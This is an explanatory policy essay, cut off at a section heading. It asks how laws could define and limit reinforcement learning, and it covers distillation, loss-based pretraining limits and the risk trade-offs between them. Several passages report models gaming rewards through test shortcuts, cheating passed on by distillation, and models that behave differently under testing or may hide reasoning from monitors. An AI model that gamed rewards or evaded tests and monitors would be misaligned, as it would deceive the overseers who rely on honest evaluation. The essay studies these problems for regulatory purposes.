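Any rule on reinforcement learning (RL), from a reporting duty to a ban, needs a definition of the training it covers. Such a definition is hard to write because several methods with other names do much the same thing. A developer barred from using RL could instead have a model answer thousands of questions, throw away the wrong answers and fine-tune the model on the right ones. This is nominally supervised fine-tuning, but the first update is the same as in a basic form of RL.

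### Imitating one's own successes

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives the answer y to some problem, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The model's average reward is:

J = Σ π(y) × R(y)

RL changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient and write it ∇J. The rewards stay fixed while the probabilities change, so:

∇J = Σ R(y) × ∇π(y)

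By a standard rule of calculus, ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives:

∇J = Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by generating answers and scoring them. REINFORCE, the simplest RL algorithm for language models, does only this. Algorithms that follow this gradient are called policy-gradient algorithms, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a more elaborate one.

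Now suppose R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The failures drop out of the sum. If p is the model's success rate, what remains is:

∇J = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over the successful answers)

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers, so the part in brackets is the direction that fine-tuning would take if its examples were the model's own successes. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two gradients side by side, which differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer gets. When a developer fine-tunes a model on its own successes, the only remaining difference is the factor p, which affects the size of the step but not its direction. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the same result for tasks with many steps.

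In the weekday task, two of the eight attempts passed. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of those two attempts and divides by eight, while fine-tuning on them divides the same sum by two. The two updates therefore differ only by a factor of 2/8, the success rate. One of the two passes was the list of copied dates, so both methods make that shortcut more likely. A law that banned RL but allowed this kind of fine-tuning would not have stopped the model from learning the shortcut.

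The version of the weekday update described earlier also subtracted the mean score, which made failures less likely. Subtracting the mean changes the update from any one group of eight attempts, but it doesn't change the average direction of the updates over many groups, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1.

### After the first step

The two methods differ after the first update. In REINFORCE, the model generates new answers after every update. In filtered fine-tuning, the developer usually makes many updates on one batch of successes before collecting more. Russo shows that these later updates no longer follow the RL gradient. They move the model towards a fixed target, the behaviour of the model that generated the batch when it succeeded.

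One of his examples shows how little a single round of this can improve performance. A player chooses at random between two slot machines, which pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the player imitates its own wins perfectly, it will choose the better machine 50.5% of the time, and its overall success rate will rise from 50% to 50.005%. That is only 1% of the improvement it would get from always choosing the better machine. If the player repeated the process, it would choose the better machine 99% of the time after about 230 rounds.

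*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the weights can also differ when a model trains on several problems at once. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 80% of attempts and a hard one in 10%. REINFORCE multiplies the two imitation gradients by 0.8 and 0.1. If a developer instead averages the successes on each problem separately and then treats the problems equally, the hard problem gets eight times as much weight relative to the easy one as it does under REINFORCE. Pooling all the successes restores the REINFORCE weights.

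Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. When Zelikman and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in *STaR* (2022), they called it an approximation to an RL objective. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues also presented their version as a form of RL in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). They had Google's PaLM 2 models generate solutions to maths and coding problems, fine-tuned the models on the correct ones, and repeated the process. This improved the models much more than fine-tuning on human solutions did, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

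On the other side, *RL-STaR* (2024) argues that the training dynamics of STaR and policy-gradient methods "differ fundamentally". *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL, especially on reasoning. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training is stable without the failures, whereas learning from them can make a model break down completely. A developer's lawyers could therefore cite respectable papers to argue either that filtered fine-tuning is RL or that it isn't.

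Many developers use both methods. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent that was fine-tuned over several rounds on attempts that had passed a check, then trained with outcome-based RL to get past a plateau. A legal line between the two methods would split this single training process, even though automatic checks of success guide the learning in both stages.

### Four definitions

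A legislature could define RL by its algorithm, its use of scores, the length of its tasks or its share of compute. The wording and numbers below are invented.

| Definition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Training with a policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO or GRPO |
| Score | Training in which scores, rankings or selection of a model's outputs determine what it learns |
| Long task | Training that rewards the result of an attempt of more than 50 actions |
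| Share | More than 10% of training compute goes to generating, scoring and learning from a model's attempts |

PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is an older relative of GRPO.

Six kinds of training make useful test cases. RL from human feedback is plainly RL, but most legislators would want to encourage developers to use it to make models refuse dangerous requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) serves similar purposes but learns from pairs of answers, without a reward model or new attempts by the model during training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, class DPO as a variant of RL from human feedback, although the algorithm looks more like supervised fine-tuning. A third case is filtered self-imitation, the method Singh and colleagues used.

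In evolution strategies, a developer makes many copies of a model, changes each copy's parameters slightly at random, scores each one and moves the original towards the changes that scored best. If two of eight altered copies passed the weekday tests, the developer would move the original towards those two. The method uses rewards but never calculates how to make a particular answer more probable, so it isn't a policy-gradient algorithm.

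The other two cases are distillation from an RL-trained model and RL during pretraining. In one form of RL during pretraining, the model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next word of a document and gets a reward if the prediction is right.

| Does the definition cover it? | Algorithm | Score | Long task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback, for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
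| DPO | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Filtered self-imitation | No | Yes | If tasks are long | If there is enough of it |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | If tasks are long | If there is enough of it |
| Distillation from an RL-trained model | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| RL during pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | If there is enough of it |

The algorithm definition gives developers the most certainty, since an engineer can tell from the training code whether it applies. But it covers safety training and misses filtered self-imitation, which is nearly the opposite of what a legislature would want. A regulator could add new algorithms to the list, but always after developers had begun to use them.

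The score definition does best in the table, but it is hard to keep it from covering everything. *GFT* (2026) shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can be written as RL. The model gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the expert's answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and each reward is divided by the probability the model assigns to that answer. When the gradient is averaged over the model's answers, the probability cancels out, leaving the usual fine-tuning gradient. To exclude supervised fine-tuning, a statute would have to cover only scores for text that a model wrote.

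A law would also have to specify which model's attempts it covers. Singh and colleagues went back to the original base model at the start of every round of fine-tuning, and CUA-Master was trained the same way. The final model therefore learns only from the successful attempts of earlier versions. If the law covered only training on a model's own successful attempts, this routine practice would exempt the final model. If it covered training on successful attempts by any model, it would apply to most synthetic data, because developers commonly check such data for quality before they use it.

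The long-task definition comes closest to the concern that led Cohen and colleagues to propose their ban, and it would not restrict ordinary safety training. How much it covers depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, as in Russo's analysis and normally in the mathematics of RL, a single paragraph would exceed the limit of 50. If each command to a tool is an action, a model could stay under the limit by combining many commands into one script, as it could with Osogami's cap on actions. A developer could also split a 200-action task into four parts with a reward for each. That might be a good outcome, since shorter tasks are easier to supervise, but it would depend on whether the rewards for the early parts took account of how the later ones went.

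The definition would also miss a lot of cheating. Solving the log-file task in Thaman's benchmark without cheating took about eight steps, so the definition would exempt training on tasks like it.

A law that defines RL training by its share of compute would still have to specify which operations count as RL. Even then, the definition gives odd results. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on training R1, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That is about 5% of the total, so a 10% threshold would miss the best-known RL-trained model of 2025 while covering Cursor's Composer 1.5, a narrower coding product.

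A share limit also rewards developers for making the rest of training bigger. Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 operations for RL and 4×10^25 for pretraining. RL is 11% of the total, so the rule applies. If the company raises pretraining to 6×10^25 and keeps RL the same, the share falls to under 8% and the rule no longer applies, even though the model is more capable.

An exemption for safety training would help with some of these problems, but it would depend on the developer's purpose. The EU already relies on purpose when it counts compute "intended to enhance" capabilities. But DeepSeek's last stage of RL was meant to make R1 both more helpful and less harmful, and a company could describe a run like that as safety training to get the exemption.

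Other proposals have the same problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would prohibit. It might cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Legislatures pass laws with vague terms and leave regulators and courts to settle the borderline cases. That is tolerable when a wrong guess leads only to an unnecessary report, but a company deciding whether it may legally start a $100 million training run needs a clearer answer.

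The score definition therefore seems good enough for a disclosure rule. For a stricter rule, a legislature would do better to combine it with a condition on task length or the tools the model can use. Even this combination leaves the distillation row of the table almost empty.

### Effects of RL in models that had none

Distillation is the hardest case for any rule based on training method, and DeepSeek gave the clearest evidence of how much a student model can gain from its teacher's RL. It fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without running any RL on those models. For comparison, it ran RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 updates.

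| Model with 32 billion parameters | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no distillation | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1, no RL | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on all three. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A rule triggered by RL would cover the weaker of the two large models in the table and exempt the stronger one.

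Distillation spreads the results of RL with little compute, but a developer must first use RL to train a model that others can learn from. DeepSeek did this with R1, which was much larger than the models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. A rule that covered the developer doing the RL would therefore still affect what models distilled from its work could learn.

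Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 difficult questions, most of them mathematical, and obtained reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models through its public interface. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. At a realistic chip speed, the fine-tuning would take roughly 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

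The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards. The number rose to 17 when the researchers also prolonged its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples had correct answers, so the model seems to have learned a way of working through problems more than the solutions. The low share of correct answers also means the researchers had not selected the examples for success, so the score definition would be hard to apply to them.

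This is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's, because the test had only thirty problems and the starting model had already been through RL in Alibaba's own post-training. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that models can appear to improve with longer thinking whether or not they have been through distillation, largely because cutting their reasoning short makes them worse. That criticism applies to the claim about thinking time, but it doesn't explain the gain from 8 problems to 15, which came from fine-tuning alone.

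Distillation can pass on cheating as well as skills. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested eight models on number puzzles with a reward that the models could cheat. Only two learned to cheat during RL. The researchers then fine-tuned models before RL on about 15,600 distilled examples, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, showed cheating. In the RL that followed, models that had not cheated before learned to do so. Among those with seven or eight billion parameters, only Llama 3.1 8B still did not.

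Removing the bad examples may not be enough either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a teacher model to have a trait and used it to produce records of tool use that resembled RL attempts. Fine-tuning on these records made student models misbehave more when acting as agents, but not on broader tests of misalignment. Some of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless.

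Some reports describe traits passing between models through unrelated data. A teacher model told to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes starts to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect may matter little for models that companies train in full. It would be a poor basis for a law, which can rest on ordinary inheritance, where the student learns traits that are evident in the teacher's outputs.

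One type of distillation, called on-policy distillation, is close to RL. The student writes its own answers and the teacher rates them, so the ratings act as a reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that one student became 16.2 percentage points more accurate this way. With another teacher, which gave higher ratings to overlong and repetitive answers, the student learned to produce those instead of learning to reason, which is reward hacking. The score definition would cover on-policy distillation, so the table has "sometimes" for distillation.

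### Counting a model's ancestors

Compute thresholds have a similar gap, and Pistillo and Villalobos have worked out ways to close it. They describe a company that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. They call the unreleased model an "incognito" model. As an early example of teaching a small model from a larger one, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

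Their simplest remedy is to apply the law to a student model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, whether or not the company released the teacher. Another is to lower the threshold for students by a factor of ten, to match the compute that distillation can save. That factor is crude because, by their own figures, some distilled models need only 60% less compute than ordinary ones (2.5 times less), while one needed 50 times less.

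The teacher rule adapts more easily to RL than the tenfold discount does. A law could treat a model as RL-trained if its developer trained it on the outputs of an RL-trained model. This would cover DeepSeek's distilled models, s1, and the OLMo models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act applied the same idea to compute, but s1's fine-tuning cost far less than the $5 million it required.

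An ancestry rule could easily cover too many models. Chatbots trained with RL have written a good deal of the text now on the internet, so almost any model pretrained on recent web pages has an RL-trained ancestor. Setting a minimum number of examples doesn't solve this, because a minimum high enough to exclude stray chatbot text would also exclude the 1,000 examples that were enough for s1. A better test is whether the developer deliberately collected another model's outputs for training, however many it used.

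The number of descendants is another difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. If every descendant of a popular open model inherited its full legal duties, hobbyists would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. A lighter duty to record which models were used as teachers would be more proportionate. Testing would be required only for large developers or for models that can do something dangerous.

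The same paper proposes ignoring fine-tuning unless it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, partly to exempt all these small modifications. The figure comes from a scaling law for pretraining, in which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2%, the smallest change detectable with confidence. RL doesn't follow that law. R1-Zero's RL used about 4% of the chip time of pretraining, so it would not have counted under the 15% rule. The proposal was reasonable for the fine-tuning of 2023, but it shows how quickly a threshold based on one training method can become wrong for another.

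Developers can also pass on the effects of RL by reusing a model's parameters. With model expansion, a developer builds a larger model around a trained smaller one, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. If the smaller model had been through RL, the larger one would start with whatever the smaller one had learned. Kickstarting and reincarnation use existing RL agents to train new ones, and in one experiment a kickstarted agent caught up with an ordinary one in about a tenth of the steps. If a cap on RL compute reset with each new model, a company could therefore accumulate far more RL than the cap was meant to allow. To prevent this, a law would have to count inherited parameters, as well as inherited examples, as part of a model's ancestry.

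A developer can also get some of the benefit of RL with no extra training. If a base model makes 200 attempts at a coding task and a program returns one that passes the tests, the result is close to what an RL-trained model would produce in one attempt. The returned code may also special-case the tests, since the program selects for passing. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would count the excess towards the threshold, though they acknowledge that the expense of each request may limit the problem. No definition of a training method could cover this case, because the selection happens after training is over.

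### What happened with gene editing

For two decades, the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms have covered plants based on the technique breeders used to alter them. The rules exempted older methods, which use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, but in 2018 the EU's highest court decided that newer gene-editing methods were not exempt. Two wheat plants with the same mutation could then face very different requirements, depending on whether a breeder had used radiation or gene editing.

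Canada instead requires a safety assessment for plants with "novel traits", whatever method produced them. A canola plant that tolerates a herbicide needs an assessment even if breeders developed it through traditional mutation breeding.

In June 2026, the EU moved closer to Canada's approach. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes a shift towards regulating plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made". If officials verify that a plant has a small number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding, it will be treated as conventional. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the strict rules and need a risk assessment. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't be treated as conventional, however small the change. The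 new rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

A statement on EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) criticised the change, accusing the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, is more favourable to gene editing but lists several remaining limits, including the lack of any similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

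The old European rule resembles a law that would cover a Qwen model trained with RL but exempt a better one distilled from R1. In both cases, the method is a poor guide to the product. But a Canadian-style rule for AI would require a way to examine the product, which is much harder for models than for plants. A laboratory can read a plant's DNA and compare it with that of a conventional variety. Nobody can yet find the tendency to cheat by reading a model's parameters, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The argument for looking at how developers train AI is therefore stronger than the one for looking at how breeders edit wheat, provided the law also takes into account what one model learns from another.

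## What happens when only one stage of training is limited?

A developer barred from using one training technique can put more effort into another. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much this matters, though they were discussing a limit on pretraining, not RL. No developer has yet adopted such a limit, but both companies published figures on their past models that show what a limit on one stage would have allowed.

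### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. AI researchers were already alarmed, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). METR had just estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because of AI, though the true figure could be from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. Then a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

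Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and specifies what developers must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow.

Loss is an average over the tokens of a text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.70 means 50%.

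Pachocki chose loss mainly because he thinks most training methods just harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, surprising new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for, will mostly follow improvements in loss. Loss also works as a measure no matter how much of the research is done by AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models at that level to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested.

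That level may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of limiting pretraining loss that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare between companies, and it doesn't correspond to any specific dangerous ability. It also doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows how low it can go, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model.

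OpenAI's data are also limited, covering 13 models and a small sample of the company's own code. Toby Ord worries that the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the first being that loss does not capture what RL adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models.

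| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model without the RL for reasoning that produced o1 and o3. A 2024 agreement among developers not to let loss fall below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were more capable. On a smaller scale, capability also rose across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

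The index deserves some caution because Anthropic built it. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic started from Epoch AI's public index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and added hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly its own. Scores on the two indexes are therefore not directly comparable, but GPT-4o scores 128.8 on the public index and 127 on Anthropic's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. The differences in Kaplan's table are also far too large to result from a quirk of one scoring method.

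Mowshowitz also notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best score on its capabilities index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. A regulator who watched only OpenAI's loss during those years would have seen little change.

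Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would restrict developers much more in 2026 than it would have in 2024. Loss also has an advantage over training compute, because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, even if the model takes fewer operations to train. One METR employee, speaking personally, preferred loss to compute for this reason. This advantage matters now that some frontier models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

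### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the reported loss without changing much about what the model can do, for example by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high and could easily make it look that way.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to each token in a group that makes up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 9.2, which raises the average to about 0.84. On paper, the developer has undone more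 than half of the improvement since GPT-4, and could probably restore the suppressed tokens later with a little fine-tuning.

An auditor who read the training code would notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should also briefly train the model themselves, to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They are less sure what to do about honest changes that happen to raise the loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

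Comparing companies is difficult even when nobody cheats. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −ln p over the passage) of 800. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.64, which is below the level where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore stop the second company first, even though its model predicts the text no better.

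Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to such criticism that an adjustment was not hard and that they hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the wording leaves room for an adjustment, but thinks a good-faith effort at a common rule shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it needs one. Each company also measured the loss in its published curves on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everyone.

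Manheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than loss, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its model on a known dataset.

### Pushing developers towards RL

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more capability from RL, which may carry more risk of misalignment. He calls the evidence for this preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a firm science of alignment. His own company's experience with flawed RL environments is one reason to take the concern seriously, but it doesn't show that the same gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes from RL than from pretraining.

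A limit on pretraining might make RL itself worse by increasing the share of rewarded attempts that use shortcuts. A developer with a fixed base model would soon use up the tasks that the model solves fairly often and have to move on to tasks that it rarely solves. Suppose that the model finds a rewarded shortcut in 1% of attempts on both kinds of task. Shortcuts would make up about 4% of rewarded attempts on tasks that it solves as intended 25% of the time, but 40% on tasks that it solves as intended only 1.5% of the time. Nobody has measured whether real training works like this, and a developer could avoid some of the problem by choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty or supplying worked examples first.

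RL might also defeat the purpose of a limit on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI system better at AI research than any person. Such a system could probably design even more capable ones without breaking the limit. They say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better pretraining, and the value of the proposal depends heavily on the answer.

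Pachocki's proposal does mention "perplexity and other measurements", so it could include a measure that RL affects. Kaplan wants to track several: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica similarly thinks that progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work of developing new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. But Kaplan's measures lack an advantage of loss. Developers can measure loss before RL begins, but they can score the finished model's capability only after the training that a limit was supposed to prevent.

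### Unused progress

A limit on loss stops a company from training a better base model, but its researchers can keep discovering how to train one. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If OpenAI's methods kept improving at the recent rate during a six-month limit at 0.76, the company could train a model with a loss of about 0.68 as soon as the limit ended. The company would cross the whole range that worries Pachocki in one step, and nobody would have studied the models in between.

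In practice, progress would probably be slower, because researchers wouldn't have better models to learn from or to help them. Keeping unused methods would still be risky, because a competitor or a foreign government could steal them and use them immediately.

Almost every way of slowing AI down has a version of this problem. Companies that move chips from capabilities research to safety research can later move them back, and companies that delay releases will have more capable models waiting. Larsen and colleagues add that Pachocki's limit would store up less unused progress than a limit on general capability would, because companies could still use their progress in post-training.

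They conclude that the proposal is incomplete but worth adopting if a reasonable third party administers it. Pachocki hasn't assigned that role to anyone. They think an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that companies could lift the limits gradually or never. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

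In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to restricting which models companies may create. He thinks this is the wrong approach because it lets the research continue, and he would rather cap the compute companies use for research. He also doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, in which case Pachocki's milestones would not be met soon. Manheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

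### A cap on RL with pretraining left free

Most proposals for rules on training methods would limit RL and leave pretraining alone, the opposite of what Pachocki suggests. Developers would then move some of their RL effort into close substitutes, such as fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts or on the outputs of an existing RL-trained model. Much of the rest would go into pretraining, where OpenAI's recent results suggest there is a lot left to gain.

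Pretraining also gives a model far more information to learn from. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from each token it predicts in pretraining. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and the model receives it only after a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. Small amounts of RL have still produced large gains, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful they are. But once those early gains run out, a developer under an RL cap would lose less by switching to pretraining.

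*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that the result would be safer. It recommends that developers rely on pure language modelling and expresses concern about RL that greatly enhances a model's capabilities. It accepts RL that makes models helpful or better aligned, as well as larger systems that call a language model many times. The argument resembles Cohen's case for exempting imitators from his ban. If RL is what teaches a model to pursue results, a very good predictor of text should have less of that tendency, even if it knows more.

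Others dispute this because a model that gets its ability from RL may be easier to monitor. Suppose two models are equally good at difficult problems, one through RL on a modest base model and the other through much more pretraining. The first writes out long reasoning that a monitor can read, while the second may do more of the work in its internal activity before it writes anything. On this view, RL makes any given base model riskier, but a developer who needs a certain level of ability may be safer getting it from a weaker base model that writes out its reasoning.

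The evidence is mixed. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero suggests that adding RL to a base model can make it behave worse, but the comparison doesn't control for ability. OpenAI, however, found that larger models had more control over what their reasoning contained, while additional post-training reduced that control. Pachocki expects auditing to get harder as loss falls, which also suggests that pretraining has dangers of its own. Some risks hardly depend on a model's tendencies, such as a user getting help with a cyberattack, and for these it makes little difference which stage of training taught the model the skill.

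Companies could probably also make up the progress lost to an RL cap faster than the progress lost to a limit on loss. During the cap, a company could pretrain better base models and build RL environments that it was not yet allowed to use. If RL took only a few per cent as much chip time as pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's first reasoning model, a company that broke the cap, or waited for it to end, might catch up in weeks. A company that broke a limit on loss would first have to pretrain a new model. The difference will be smaller for companies that, like Cursor, now use more compute for later training than for pretraining.

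### When a limit on one technique lowers total risk

Whether a limit helps depends on how much of the lost capability a developer can recover with other techniques, and on how risky those techniques are. Let r₁ be the risk added by each point of capability gained through the limited technique, and r₂ the risk added by each point gained through its substitute. Let s be the share of the lost capability that the developer recovers with the substitute. For every point that the limit prevents, total risk falls by r₁ and rises by s × r₂. The limit therefore lowers total risk only if:

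s < r₁ / r₂

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer would normally gain 10 points of capability from pretraining and 10 from RL in a year. Each point from pretraining adds 1 unit of risk, and each point from RL adds 2. A limit cuts the gain from one technique to 4 points.

| Limit | Points from pretraining | Points from RL | Total capability gained | Total risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
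| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| On pretraining, with 2 of 6 lost points recovered | 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| On pretraining, with 4 of 6 lost points recovered | 4 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| On RL, with all 6 lost points recovered | 16 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

With these numbers, limiting pretraining reduces risk only if the developer recovers less than half of the capability it loses. In the third row, the model is both less capable and more dangerous than it would have been without a limit. Limiting RL reduces risk even when the developer recovers everything. If pretraining were the riskier technique, these results would be reversed.

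The formula helps explain why Kaplan and the AI Futures Project reach different judgements about the same proposal. Larsen and colleagues want to slow down because they think alignment, security and society are all unprepared for much more capable AI, so a point of capability worries them wherever it comes from. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, a limit lowers risk whenever the substitute doesn't fully replace the lost capability. Kaplan suspects that r₂ is higher when the substitute is RL, so he has to worry about even partial replacement.

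The two techniques may instead support each other. In the artificial tasks that Zhang, Neubig and Yue studied, RL worked best just beyond what pretraining had covered and achieved little on unfamiliar material. If frontier models are similar, a limit on pretraining would make further RL less productive, and developers might gain less from both. In the formula, s would then be negative, and the limit would lower risk whatever the values of r₁ and r₂. Under an RL cap, by contrast, every improvement in pretraining could make the permitted amount of RL more powerful.

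Developers are also likely to recover a larger share over time. A company that loses access to a technique has little to replace it with a month later, but a year later it will have moved staff and chips to the alternatives. A limit of a few months is therefore more likely to satisfy the condition than one of several years, which supports Pachocki's idea of a temporary limit more than it supports a permanent statutory cap.

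Nobody has good estimates of r₁ or r₂, and a single value for RL may not exist, since the risk depends so much on what the environments reward. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to work on part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during RL make a given trait, such as a misaligned one, more common. If the method works on frontier models, a regulator could ask for limits on the pressures that cause harm. A developer could then comply by changing its rewards, without moving effort to another stage of training.

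## Could a regulator check how much reinforcement learning a developer does?

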